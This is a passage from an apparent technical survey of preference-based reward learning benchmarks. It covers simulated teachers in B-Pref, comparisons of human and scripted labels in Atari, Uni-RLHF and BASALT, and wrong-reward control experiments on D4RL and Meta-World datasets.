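McLean and colleagues measured the effect on algorithms that learn ten tasks at once from the true reward. A published comparison gave success rates of 88.7% for an algorithm called MOORE and 71.8% for an older one, Soft Modularization, but the MOORE figure came from tests with V2 rewards and the Soft Modularization figure from tests with V1. When McLean and colleagues ran both with V2, MOORE's lead disappeared. It reached 83.2%, and Soft Modularization reached 84.9%.

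They didn't test preference learning, but the change would also affect B-Pref's teachers. In the pick-and-place task, the maximum reward per step is around 1,200 under V1 and 10 under V2. If two 25-step segments differ by 1% of the maximum at each step, their total rewards differ by 300 under V1 and 2.5 under V2. Stoc would practically never pick the worse segment under V1, but would pick it about 8% of the time under V2. Oracle's answers don't depend on scale, but they could still change because V1 and V2 reward different movements.

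The installation instructions for *B-Pref* have users download the latest development version of Meta-World, without specifying a release. Two researchers who followed them at different times could therefore have used different rewards, and so different teachers. Meta-World+, a library from McLean and colleagues, lets users choose between the two versions of the rewards.

### How recent papers use the teachers

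Many newer methods build on PEBBLE. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several, including RUNE, which encourages exploration where the reward networks disagree; QPA, which chooses queries relevant to the current policy; and RIME, which tries to filter out wrong answers. Researchers often keep some of B-Pref's teachers and tasks but change the rest of the test.

*Residual Reward Models* uses B-Pref's Stoc and Mistake teachers and raises the mistake rate to 15% in some runs. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five flaws to a teacher who approves or rejects one recording at a time. This teacher skips with some probability, whereas B-Pref's teacher skips a query based on the segments' rewards.

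#### Errors with a pattern

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, question whether random errors are a good test, because they are relatively easy to filter out. If a learned reward predicts with 99% confidence that one segment is better and the teacher prefers the other, the teacher's answer looks suspicious. An error that depends on what the segments contain is harder to recognise, because the learner can mistake it for part of the preference.

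Researchers started with a perfect teacher and reversed 10% to 40% of its answers. In one version, the teacher was more likely to make an error when two segments looked alike. In another, errors depended on how much torque the robot used. Another version reversed the answers where the learned reward was least certain.

RIME, which was designed for random errors, did much worse under some of these patterns, and methods without a filter outperformed it in most settings. On Walker, however, RIME handled errors linked to torque better than random ones, and its advantage grew as errors became more frequent.

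The criticism applies more to Mistake than to Stoc, whose errors already depend on how close the two totals are. But Stoc's errors depend only on the true reward, so it can't represent a teacher who is misled by a robot's appearance.

#### Several teachers at once

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the parameter β to simulate a group of teachers. Most have β = 1, like Stoc. One has either β = 0 and answers at random, or β = −1 and tends to prefer the worse segment. If two segments have total rewards of 30 and 25, a teacher with β = −1 picks the worse one 99% of the time.

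TriTrust-PBRL extends PEBBLE by learning a trust value α for each teacher alongside the shared reward. The predicted preference depends on α times the difference between the two segments' total learned rewards. A negative α reverses a teacher's answers, so even a consistently wrong teacher provides useful information.

The formula alone doesn't show which teachers are right, because reversing the learned reward and all the trust values leaves every prediction unchanged. To resolve this, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust in every teacher and a learned reward of 0, so the majority determines the direction. In a simulation without a robot, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable teachers and one adversarial one, but the wrong direction every time with one reliable teacher and three adversarial ones.

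On the robot tasks, including Walker and Sweep Into, the researchers tested only groups with a reliable majority. The method learned good policies where ordinary PEBBLE collapsed, and it also did better than RIME with an adversarial teacher. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME wasn't designed for a teacher who is consistently wrong.

In B-Pref's original code, `teacher_beta=-1` is a special value that selects the perfectly rational teacher. Anyone who repeats this experiment with that setting, without changing the code, would get an Oracle instead of the intended adversary.

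#### Familiar names for different tasks

Papers can also use the same task names for different tasks. *PAWS* (2026) reports results on Button Press and Sweep Into, but in versions that randomize the goal and the robot's starting position. The agent observes the goal but no longer sees the robot's previous state. *PAWS* also learns from a fixed set of recordings, while PEBBLE collects new experience as it learns. Success rates from *PAWS* and B-Pref are therefore not comparable, even with the same number of queries.

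## How simulated feedback compares with feedback from people

Researchers use simulated teachers to find out which algorithm would work best with people. This works only if the algorithms rank the same with human teachers as with simulated ones. To check this, a study has to test at least two algorithms with both kinds of feedback, and few studies do. Most compare a single algorithm's scores under the two kinds of feedback, which shows whether people's answers are usable but not whether the ranking stays the same.

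### Where a simulated teacher is unrealistic

*B-Pref* acknowledges that its individual teachers may not exactly model real people. All six compute their answers from the exact true reward, including those that then make errors. In the racing game Enduro, for example, points accumulate continuously with the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by one point. A perfect simulated teacher always prefers the clip with the extra point, while a person would probably call it a tie. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that the learned reward couldn't reproduce many of these fine distinctions, although it picked up important events such as crashes.

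A simulated teacher's errors are also usually independent. Suppose five teachers each answer wrongly 10% of the time, and a researcher takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If all five misread the same clips, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and hiring more teachers doesn't help.

A simulated teacher applies the same criterion to every query. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from scores people give an agent as it acts, assumes that people's standards drift. It therefore compares only scores given within a short time window, and it combines reward models learned from many people to even out individual differences.

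People also get tired and misread clips. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed a while to understand what was happening in a very short clip. Their agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes, when it was trained with human feedback. They suspect the short clips confused the raters.

### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from a perfect simulated teacher on eight simulated robot tasks. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they worked significantly better. This was apparently because people had been asked to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward also had a bonus for standing upright, but it was less helpful.

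On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human answers mostly did as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated ones. Enduro was an exception. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom receives the reward for doing so. People gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm.

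These comparisons are rough, because each human result comes from a single run and each simulated result is an average of three or five runs. One of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the robot tasks. The paper suggests that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and an uneven pace of labelling could explain why people did worse on some games, but doesn't separate these causes.

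Ibarz and colleagues compared human and simulated preference labels by training agents on nine Atari games with demonstrations and up to 6,800 labels. The two kinds of label did about equally well in most games. Human labels did better only in BeamRider, and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration.

The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their labels. To see how much this mattered, the researchers gave the simulated teacher various error rates. Errors at the human rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, so they explain part of the poor result there, but not the results in Breakout and Pong.

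In those two games, people taught the agent a different task from the one the score rewards. In one, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. None of B-Pref's teachers would reproduce this, because their answers all derive from the true reward, whereas these people consistently preferred something else.

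The simulated teacher also gave feedback more often, after every round of training, while people labelled clips about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. Some of the gap may therefore come from the delay in human feedback rather than its content.

### Crowd labels in Uni-RLHF

The largest comparison comes from *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), a labelling platform with datasets and reference algorithms. About 100 paid workers, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research, compared pairs of clips. Each walking or running task had 2,000 queries, with clips of 200 steps (four seconds).

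To control label quality, the researchers gave workers written rules for each task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. They also mixed in some queries that they had answered themselves, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold. In a test on a driving task, the examples and the filter each improved accuracy significantly, and agreement with the researchers' own labels reached 98%.

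That figure measures agreement with the researchers, and the filter selects for that agreement. The rules also settle many cases in advance. In the driving task, a car that reaches the finish line beats one that doesn't. If that doesn't separate them, a car that avoids collisions beats one that crashes, and if they are still tied, the faster car wins. A crowd that follows such rules resembles a simulated teacher more than an unsupervised person does.

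Yuan and colleagues then trained reward models on the crowd's labels and on scripted labels, which a program computed from the true reward. The reward models were either simple networks, which score each step separately, or transformers, which take earlier steps into account and learn how much weight to give each step. They used each learned reward to train three algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) that learn from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment.

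The table gives average scores over three seeds, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The MuJoCo tasks are Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. In AntMaze a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and in Adroit a robot hand manipulates a pen, a door or a hammer.

| Tasks | Algorithm | Simple network, scripted | Simple network, crowd | Transformer, scripted | Transformer, crowd |
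|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | IQL | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| MuJoCo | CQL | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| MuJoCo | TD3BC | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| AntMaze | CQL | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| AntMaze | TD3BC | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Adroit | IQL | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Adroit | CQL | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Adroit | TD3BC | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

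On AntMaze and Adroit, the three algorithms rank in the same order under scripted labels and crowd labels. On MuJoCo, the top two, TD3BC and IQL, swap places. With the simple network, TD3BC is slightly ahead of IQL under scripted labels but far behind under crowd labels. With the transformer, IQL is ahead under scripted labels and TD3BC is ahead under crowd labels.

The two swaps are probably mostly noise. On one Walker2d dataset, TD3BC with the simple network and crowd labels averaged 74.5 across runs, with a standard deviation of 59.1. On another, the simple network scored 26.3 with crowd labels and 86.0 with scripted ones. The transformer reached 84.1 from the same crowd labels, so they contained the necessary information.

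The choice of reward model is more relevant to reward learning, and the best choice seems to depend on the kind of label. The simple network does best in five of the nine rows with scripted labels, but the transformer does best in eight with crowd labels. A researcher who had used only scripted labels would have seen little reason to prefer the transformer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer suits human judgement better because it can single out key events in a clip. However, some of these differences are tiny, and three seeds are too few to confirm the pattern.

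Crowd labels also led to higher scores than scripted ones in all five Atari games tested, although the difference was small in three of them. The largest difference was in Breakout, where crowd labels led to a score of 33.5 and scripted labels to 3.0. Ibarz and colleagues found the reverse in the same game. The instructions may explain the conflicting results. Yuan and colleagues told workers that the clip with more points was better and asked them to play the game for at least ten minutes, which left them less scope to teach a task of their own. The training methods also differ, so this is only one possible explanation.

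The researchers scored three driving tasks by the rate of successful trips, which was the actual goal, rather than by the return. Crowd labels led to an average success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for scripted labels. The crowd-label result was about the same as the 0.70 achieved with the true reward, whose eight terms the researchers had adjusted repeatedly.

In the other tasks, Yuan and colleagues scored agents by the return under the programmed reward, which they acknowledge as a limitation. For Walker2d, they told workers to reject a robot that walks on one leg, even if it gets further. A learner that follows this rule may score lower for doing what people asked. With fixed datasets, an agent can also sometimes score well with a wrong reward.

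### Recent comparisons

Newer papers often add a small experiment with people to a larger set of simulated ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested its own method on seven datasets, where the average score was 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones. On one of the two Walker2d datasets, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, although the paper describes the drop on Walker2d as slight. Two other tasks have identical scripted results, including the standard deviations, which may be a copying error. Because the comparison covers only one method, it can't show whether human labels would change how methods rank.

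*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives some evidence that an advantage found with simulated feedback can carry over to feedback from people. Its method, R4, learns from ratings of whole episodes. Human ratings often differed between episodes with similar returns, while simulated ratings did not. With human ratings, R4 still learned significantly faster and reached higher returns than the methods it was compared with in both domains tested, and its results were only slightly worse than with simulated ratings.

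Experiments with people can also expose the true reward to those giving feedback. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers answered 400 queries about a robot arm opening a window, and the paper's method did better than PEBBLE. The interface displayed each clip's total reward above it as a "soft reference". Volunteers could have picked the clip with the higher number without watching the robot, so their answers may be closer to a simulated teacher's than the experiment suggests.

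#### Comparing types of feedback

The problem is harder when researchers compare types of feedback, because each type needs its own simulation. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six types in ten environments. Besides comparisons and demonstrations, they used four others:

- **Ratings** score a segment from 1 to 10 according to its return.
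- **Corrections** replace a segment with a better one from a trained expert.
- **Descriptions** give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions.
- **Descriptive preferences** pick the better of two such groups.

The two descriptive types of feedback generally gave the best results, although demonstrations did best on the Swimmer robot. When the researchers added noise to the underlying rewards, descriptions held up better than ratings or comparisons.

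The results with simulated descriptions don't show that people should give descriptions. Each simulated description is an average of true rewards, so the learner receives numbers that come almost directly from the hidden reward function. A person would have to assign a number to a group of robot poses and joint movements, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are hard to collect in practice. They also used 10,000 items of each feedback type, although a demonstration takes a person much longer than a comparison. They leave real human feedback to future work and suggest fitting the simulated noise to measurements from experiments with people.

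#### A simulator trained on human judgements

Another option is to learn the simulated teacher from people. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which is about training language models, uses a large reward model trained on real human feedback. The model scores two responses to a prompt, converts the scores into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and samples a choice from that probability. This teacher applies a much richer criterion than one written in a few lines of code, and it is still fast and repeatable. But its random errors are independent, and it doesn't reproduce the way people get tired or change their minds. Training it also requires a large amount of human feedback, which most robot tasks don't have.

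### BASALT and human judgement as a score

All the tests so far use tasks with a programmed reward. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) instead proposed tasks in the video game Minecraft that deliberately have no reward function. Participants get a description of each task in ordinary language, such as "find a cave" or "build a house that fits in with a village".

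An environment can leak a hidden reward through the end of an episode or a score on the screen because a program computes that reward. In BASALT, no program can recognise a good house, so the environment has no such reward to leak. A constant reward that encourages the agent to stay alive won't teach it to build a house either. According to *BEDD* (2023), a dataset of demonstrations and evaluations for these tasks, this sets BASALT apart from most benchmarks used for human feedback, where the learner doesn't depend on that feedback to identify the task.

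Without a reward there is no return to compute, so people watch two agents attempt the same task and decide which did better. The organisers convert these judgements into ratings with TrueSkill, a system similar to chess ratings. An agent's rating rises when it wins a comparison, and rises more if its opponent was rated highly.

Such a rating is relative to the other agents in the pool, so one agent comes first even if every agent builds a bad house. Ratings from different years are comparable only if some of the same agents take part in both.

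*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three winning teams in the first competition used very different methods and reached similar overall results, but did well on different tasks. A ranking based on one task would therefore have been a poor guide to performance on the others. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2022 competition, which focused on using human feedback to fine-tune large pretrained models and again used human judges and TrueSkill.

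An agent can earn a good rating in BASALT without learning a reward. Teams may use any kind of feedback that contractors who know Minecraft could give. Unlike its sister competition, MineRL Diamond, BASALT doesn't restrict methods to stop participants from building in their own knowledge of the game. A team can therefore win with careful demonstrations or hand-written rules. This is reasonable in a contest to solve tasks, but it makes the results harder to interpret as a test of reward learning.

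Human judges can also assess qualities that a robot's programmed reward leaves out. Yuan and colleagues trained a walking robot whose movements could be set to look more or less human, then showed five people three clips without telling them the settings. All five correctly identified the most humanlike clip, and four correctly identified the least humanlike. This was only a quick check, but no formula for the robot's return could have measured how humanlike the clips looked.

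### What the human tests cost

The price of labels isn't always the main obstacle. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

Repeating an experiment over many runs and conditions is much more expensive with human feedback than with simulated feedback, as the estimate for B-Pref showed. Someone also has to be available throughout each run, and a run of 500 rounds lasts more than ten days at the labelling pace of Ibarz and colleagues.

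Speed is the most obvious argument for simulation, but control over errors is at least as important. Ibarz and colleagues could tell careless mistakes from a different goal only because they could set a simulated teacher's error rate and observe the effect. With human labels alone, they would have seen a poor score in Montezuma's Revenge but could not have told how much each cause contributed. Researchers can also use the exact return to measure how far the agent is from a known target.

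A simulated test can establish whether an algorithm recovers a known reward from labels of a stated quality. It is useful for finding bugs and for comparing versions of an algorithm over many seeds. But an algorithm that fails with a perfect simulated teacher may still succeed with people, as Enduro and Breakout show. Tests with people establish whether they can teach a particular task with a particular interface and set of instructions. The instructions deserve as much attention as the algorithm, because changing their wording can change what people teach.

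There is still too little evidence to say how often rankings carry over. A practical compromise is to narrow down the candidates with simulated teachers, then test at least the best two with people. Published human labels, such as those from Uni-RLHF, can be reused, but only for algorithms that learn from fixed data. An algorithm that chooses its own queries needs labels for clips that nobody has seen before. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels collected at the start of training, one of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

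## Testing a benchmark by training on wrong rewards

A researcher can check whether a benchmark measures reward learning by training an agent on a reward known to be wrong. If this agent scores about as well as one trained on the learned reward, the second agent's score is not evidence that the algorithm inferred anything. Kostrikov and colleagues ran this control on Hopper with their untrained discriminator. The control works even if nobody has found the leak, because it measures the combined effect of everything except the learned reward.

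### Choosing the wrong rewards

A control run changes only the reward and keeps the environment or dataset, the reinforcement-learning algorithm, the amount of training and the tuning budget the same.

| Replacement for the learned reward | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|
| Zero on every step | the agent needs no reward, for example because the algorithm copies good recordings |
| A positive constant | longer episodes are better, and the agent can tell when they end |
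| A negative constant | shorter episodes are better, and the agent can tell when they end |
| Random numbers | noise is enough, or the average of the noise acts as a constant |
| A reward fitted to shuffled labels | the training code supplies a useful reward by itself |

Setting the reward to zero doesn't always remove the agent's incentives. SAC, for example, adds a bonus at every step for acting unpredictably. In a variable-horizon environment, this bonus can favour longer or shorter episodes, depending on its sign.

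Random rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so over many steps they act like a constant positive reward with noise. Drawing them between −1 and 1 avoids this because they then average 0.

Shuffling the labels is the most thorough of these controls, but it takes the most work because the researcher has to fit a new reward. For preferences, the researcher keeps the pairs of segments and randomly reassigns the teacher's answers among them. This removes only the connection between behaviour and answers, and leaves the network, the number of queries and the rescaling unchanged. The fitted reward is then roughly constant, with some noise, and its level comes from the code. The researcher can therefore see whether the code produces a positive or negative reward, which a constant chosen by hand can't show.

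When the algorithm learns from demonstrations, the researcher can shuffle the "expert" and "learner" labels on the discriminator's training steps. If half the steps have each label, the discriminator's output settles near 0.5, and GAIL's positive formula gives the same constant reward as in the Hopper run.

Researchers can also train an agent on the true reward with its sign reversed. This is the strictest control because the agent should do badly. If it still does well, its score hardly depends on the reward it was trained on.

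### Measuring the gain over the best control

The usual normalised return compares a learner with a random policy. To measure what the learned reward adds, the best control should take the random policy's place:

gain = (learner's return − best control's return) / (true-reward agent's return − best control's return)

The numbers in this example are invented. Two learners, A and B, control a robot whose episodes end when it falls.

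| Run | Return | Normalised against a random policy | Gain over the best control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 20 | 0 | |
| Zero reward | 150 | 0.04 | |
| Negative constant | 15 | 0.00 | |
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | 940 | 0.31 | |
| Shuffled labels | 950 | 0.31 | |
| Positive constant | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Learner B | 1,200 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Learner A | 2,600 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 3,000 | 1 | 1 |

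B's gain over the positive constant is an eighth of A's, although on the usual scale B seems to have learned almost half as much as A. An agent that has learned only to stay upright could get most of B's score. With few runs, even B's gain is doubtful. If each average has a standard error of 100, B's lead of 200 over the positive constant has a standard error of about 141, so it could easily be due to chance.

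As in tuning, picking the best of several noisy results slightly inflates the winning score, so the test is a little too strict unless the researcher reruns the winning control with new seeds. A more serious problem is that when the agent trained on the true reward barely beats the best control, the gain's denominator is close to zero and the gain can take almost any value. It is then better to report that the benchmark can't separate the learners.

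### Fixed datasets that pass without a useful reward

The largest published control experiments use offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns only from fixed recordings, as in the Uni-RLHF experiments. D4RL is a popular collection of such recordings. Its datasets vary in quality. For the simulated robots, "random" data come from a random policy, "medium" data from a partly trained agent and "expert" data from a well-trained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything an agent did while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert data.

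In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown examined which D4RL tasks could test a learned reward. They replaced the reward on every recorded step with zero or with the dataset's average reward. An early version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), had already searched for tasks where such rewards fail. The 2023 paper reports returns for 17 tasks, averaged over three seeds. The table shows nine of them.

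| Task | True reward | Average reward on every step | Zero on every step | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 0% |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | 2.5% |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | 0% |
| Half-Cheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 20.0% |
| Maze2D, small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 87.3% |
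| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3% |
| Flow, merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 57.7% |
| Kitchen, complete | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 25.0% |

The drop is the true-reward agent's lead over the best alternative, divided by its lead over the worst. It was below 5% in ten of the 17 tasks. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept the last five tasks in the table. They conclude that reward learning matters most when the data are random or come from many different tasks. In Maze2D, for instance, a ball travels between random points, and only the reward identifies where it should end up.

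Some of the five are less convincing than others. For the kitchen task, the printed scores are the same with the true reward and with a reward of zero, so the 25% drop must come from digits lost in rounding or be an error. Half-Cheetah with random data only just reaches the threshold. The agent trained on the true reward earned 11 there, compared with about 4,100 on the medium data, so a learned reward can match the true one without producing an agent that can run.

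Half-Cheetah's expert data have a similar problem. The three rewards gave similar returns, each about an eighth of what the same algorithm achieved with medium data. The task can't distinguish the rewards because the algorithm fails with all three.

#### What the algorithm does with a constant

The algorithm behind these scores, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to high returns:

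weight = exp[(R − V(s)) / β]

R is the return that followed the action in the recording, V(s) is the algorithm's estimate of the return from that state, and β controls how strongly the difference between them affects the weight. If every reward is zero, R and V(s) are both zero, so every weight is 1 and AWR becomes behavioural cloning.

If the constant is not zero, R depends on how long the recording continues. A positive constant gives more weight to actions from longer recordings, and a negative constant gives more weight to actions from shorter ones. Shin and colleagues point out that termination can therefore leak information from a fixed dataset too.

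The results fit this explanation. On all five Hopper datasets, where recordings end when the robot falls, the average reward did better than zero, by about 230 points on the medium data. On Half-Cheetah's medium and medium-replay data, where all recordings have the same length, the two were within 3% of each other. Comparing a constant reward with zero can therefore separate the effect of the leak from that of copying.

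#### How a useless reward changes the reading of a score

Shin and colleagues also tested their own preference learner, with a simulated teacher and five ways of choosing queries. They report its scores on a scale where a random policy has 0 and an agent trained on the true reward has 100. The table puts the better of the two uninformative rewards on that scale. (The calculation treats the paper's "random" column as the return of a random policy, because its value is identical for all five Half-Cheetah datasets.)

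| Task | Better of zero and average reward | Learned rewards, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 103.6 | 89.4 to 93.6 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 97.5 | 94.4 to 103.0 |
| Maze2D, small maze | 12.8 | 61.3 to 93.5 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | −11.5 | 44.4 to 86.4 |

The controls are needed to interpret the scores of 93.6 on Hopper and 93.5 in the small maze, which would otherwise look like equal successes. On Hopper, all five learned rewards did worse than a constant reward. In the maze, the best learned reward closed over 90% of the gap between the constant and the true reward.

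The paper also introduces tasks that use one dataset to train policies for several goals. In a version of CartPole without termination, a random policy produced 1,000 recordings of 200 steps each. The researchers used these recordings to train one policy to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counterclockwise. The balancing policy kept the pole up and the cart in view for 111 steps on average, compared with 23 in the recordings. The counterclockwise policy spun the pole in the correct direction for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings.

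This design has a built-in control. A constant reward leads to the same behaviour whichever way the teacher wants the pole to spin, and no single behaviour can spin it in both directions. An algorithm that succeeds at both goals must therefore have used the teacher's preferences.

### Why caution can replace a reward

Behavioural cloning explains how an agent trained without a reward can match the recordings it learns from, but not how it can outperform them. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that such agents often outperform their recordings. They trained ATAC, an offline algorithm, on Hopper's medium data with a reward of zero. The robots in the recordings stayed up for 457 steps on average and cloned policies for 541, while ATAC's policy stayed up for 999.7 of the 1,000 possible steps.

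All offline algorithms learn from recorded data, which doesn't show what happens after an action nobody tried. An algorithm that overestimates the value of such an action will choose it. Most offline algorithms are therefore pessimistic, which means they assign low values to anything outside the data.

A simplified calculation shows how pessimism shapes behavior when the reward is useless. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the algorithm gives any unrecorded state a value of −200. If the reward is always zero, a policy that leaves the recorded states after 20 steps has a return of −200 × 0.99²⁰, or about −164, while one that never leaves them has a return of 0. The agent therefore learns to stay in the recorded states, which means it learns not to fall if the recordings contain no fallen robots.

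The same thing happens with a reward of −1 per step. Staying within the data forever returns −100. Leaving it after 20 steps returns −182, made up of −18 for those steps and −164 for what follows. An ordinary algorithm that treats the fall as a termination would count only the −18 and learn to fall. Li and colleagues call the pessimistic agent's tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. Unlike the survival bias of GAIL's positive reward, it comes from how the algorithm treats missing data, not from the sign of the reward.

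Staying alive helps an agent do its task only if the training data link the two. In the paper's grid-world example, an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm found the key whether it was trained with zero rewards, random rewards or the reverse of the true reward. Cloning the recorded behavior failed because it also copied the moves that led to the lava.

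Li and colleagues prove that a wrong reward does little harm under three main conditions:

1. The data cover everything that the best policy would do.
2. The algorithm is pessimistic enough to avoid leaving the data, in the long run and not only at the next step.
3. Among policies that stay within the data, those that do best under the wrong reward also do nearly as well as possible under the true one.

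The third condition is called a positive data bias. If such policies lose at most ε of the true return, the bias is 1/ε. It is infinite when all the data come from an optimal policy, because staying within the data then means acting optimally. Poor data can also have a positive bias if longer recordings tend to be better, as happens when a fall or a human intervention cuts bad ones short.

### Where wrong rewards succeed and fail

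Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks. They used three wrong rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows ATAC's results over ten seeds, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
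| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium data, training on any of the three wrong rewards gave better results than training on the true one. The score in these data is almost proportional to episode length, so surviving is nearly the whole task. The medium-replay data contain more varied behaviour, including many ways to survive without hopping well, and training on the true reward made a large difference there. More varied data can therefore make a benchmark more sensitive to the reward, but they also make learning harder when the reward is poor.

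Half-Cheetah recordings all have the same length, so none has an advantage from surviving longer. With medium data, agents trained on the wrong rewards did about as well as cloning. With medium-expert data, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward, because an agent could stay within the data whether it ran well or badly.

Whether a dataset passes the test also depends on the algorithm. On the same medium-expert data, CQL scored 75.2 with the true reward and 81.2 with a reward of zero. Decision transformer, which predicts actions from past behaviour and a requested return, scored 78.8 with the true reward and 81.1 with zero. A dataset that can test learned rewards with ATAC may therefore be useless with CQL or decision transformer, so a published control can't replace a control run with the algorithm under study.

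On Meta-World, the researchers tested each policy on 50 new goals. For inserting a peg, ATAC's success rate was 82% when trained with the true reward and 88% when trained with zero reward, compared with 58% for behavior cloning. For inserting an object by hand, ATAC's success rate fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zero reward.

#### What the researchers' choices contributed

These agents did get some information about the task, because Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each combination of dataset and reward and kept the one with the best true score. Choosing among four settings conveys at most two bits. It is also fair to the control, since researchers tune learners in the same way.

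How the researchers handled endings probably matters more. For the wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, they deleted the recorded steps on which the robot fell. Otherwise the data would have included the fall as an absorbing state, and a fallen robot would have counted as "surviving". In Meta-World, they added a termination when the agent reached the goal, so that success became a state where it could remain forever. They say that ordinary Meta-World data, in which every recording lasts 500 steps, generally have no positive bias.

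The paper explains the technical justification for both choices. But each choice required someone to know whether an ending was good or bad, which is the same information that a termination leak conveys.

Deleting the falls also makes the failures harder to interpret. With the true reward, CQL scored 81.4 on Walker2d's medium data, but only 2.1 after the researchers deleted the falls. Deleting these endings was enough to make CQL fail, so its score of 2.0 with zero reward doesn't show how sensitive it is to the reward. ATAC's results are easier to interpret because its score hardly changed when the falls were deleted.

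The theory doesn't account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data. The experiments didn't include camera images or algorithms that learn a model of the environment. Li and colleagues also warn that data can be biased against what a user wants, in which case even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

#### Scoring the dataset

They recommend running wrong-reward controls alongside the true reward, and propose a score for the dataset itself:

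estimated bias = J* / max(J* − lowest control, 0)

J* is an estimate of the best possible return, and the lowest control is the worst result among the zero, random and reversed rewards. If J* is 100, the bias calculated from ATAC's results is 100 / 8.5, or about 12, for Hopper's medium data and 1.7 for Half-Cheetah's medium-expert data. For Walker2d's expert data, every control exceeds 100, so the bias is infinite.

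This score uses the worst-performing control because it measures whether the data keep the agent performing well whichever wrong reward it is trained on. The best-performing control is the relevant one for judging a learned reward, since a single useless reward that does well is enough to explain a high score.

### Datasets built to need a reward

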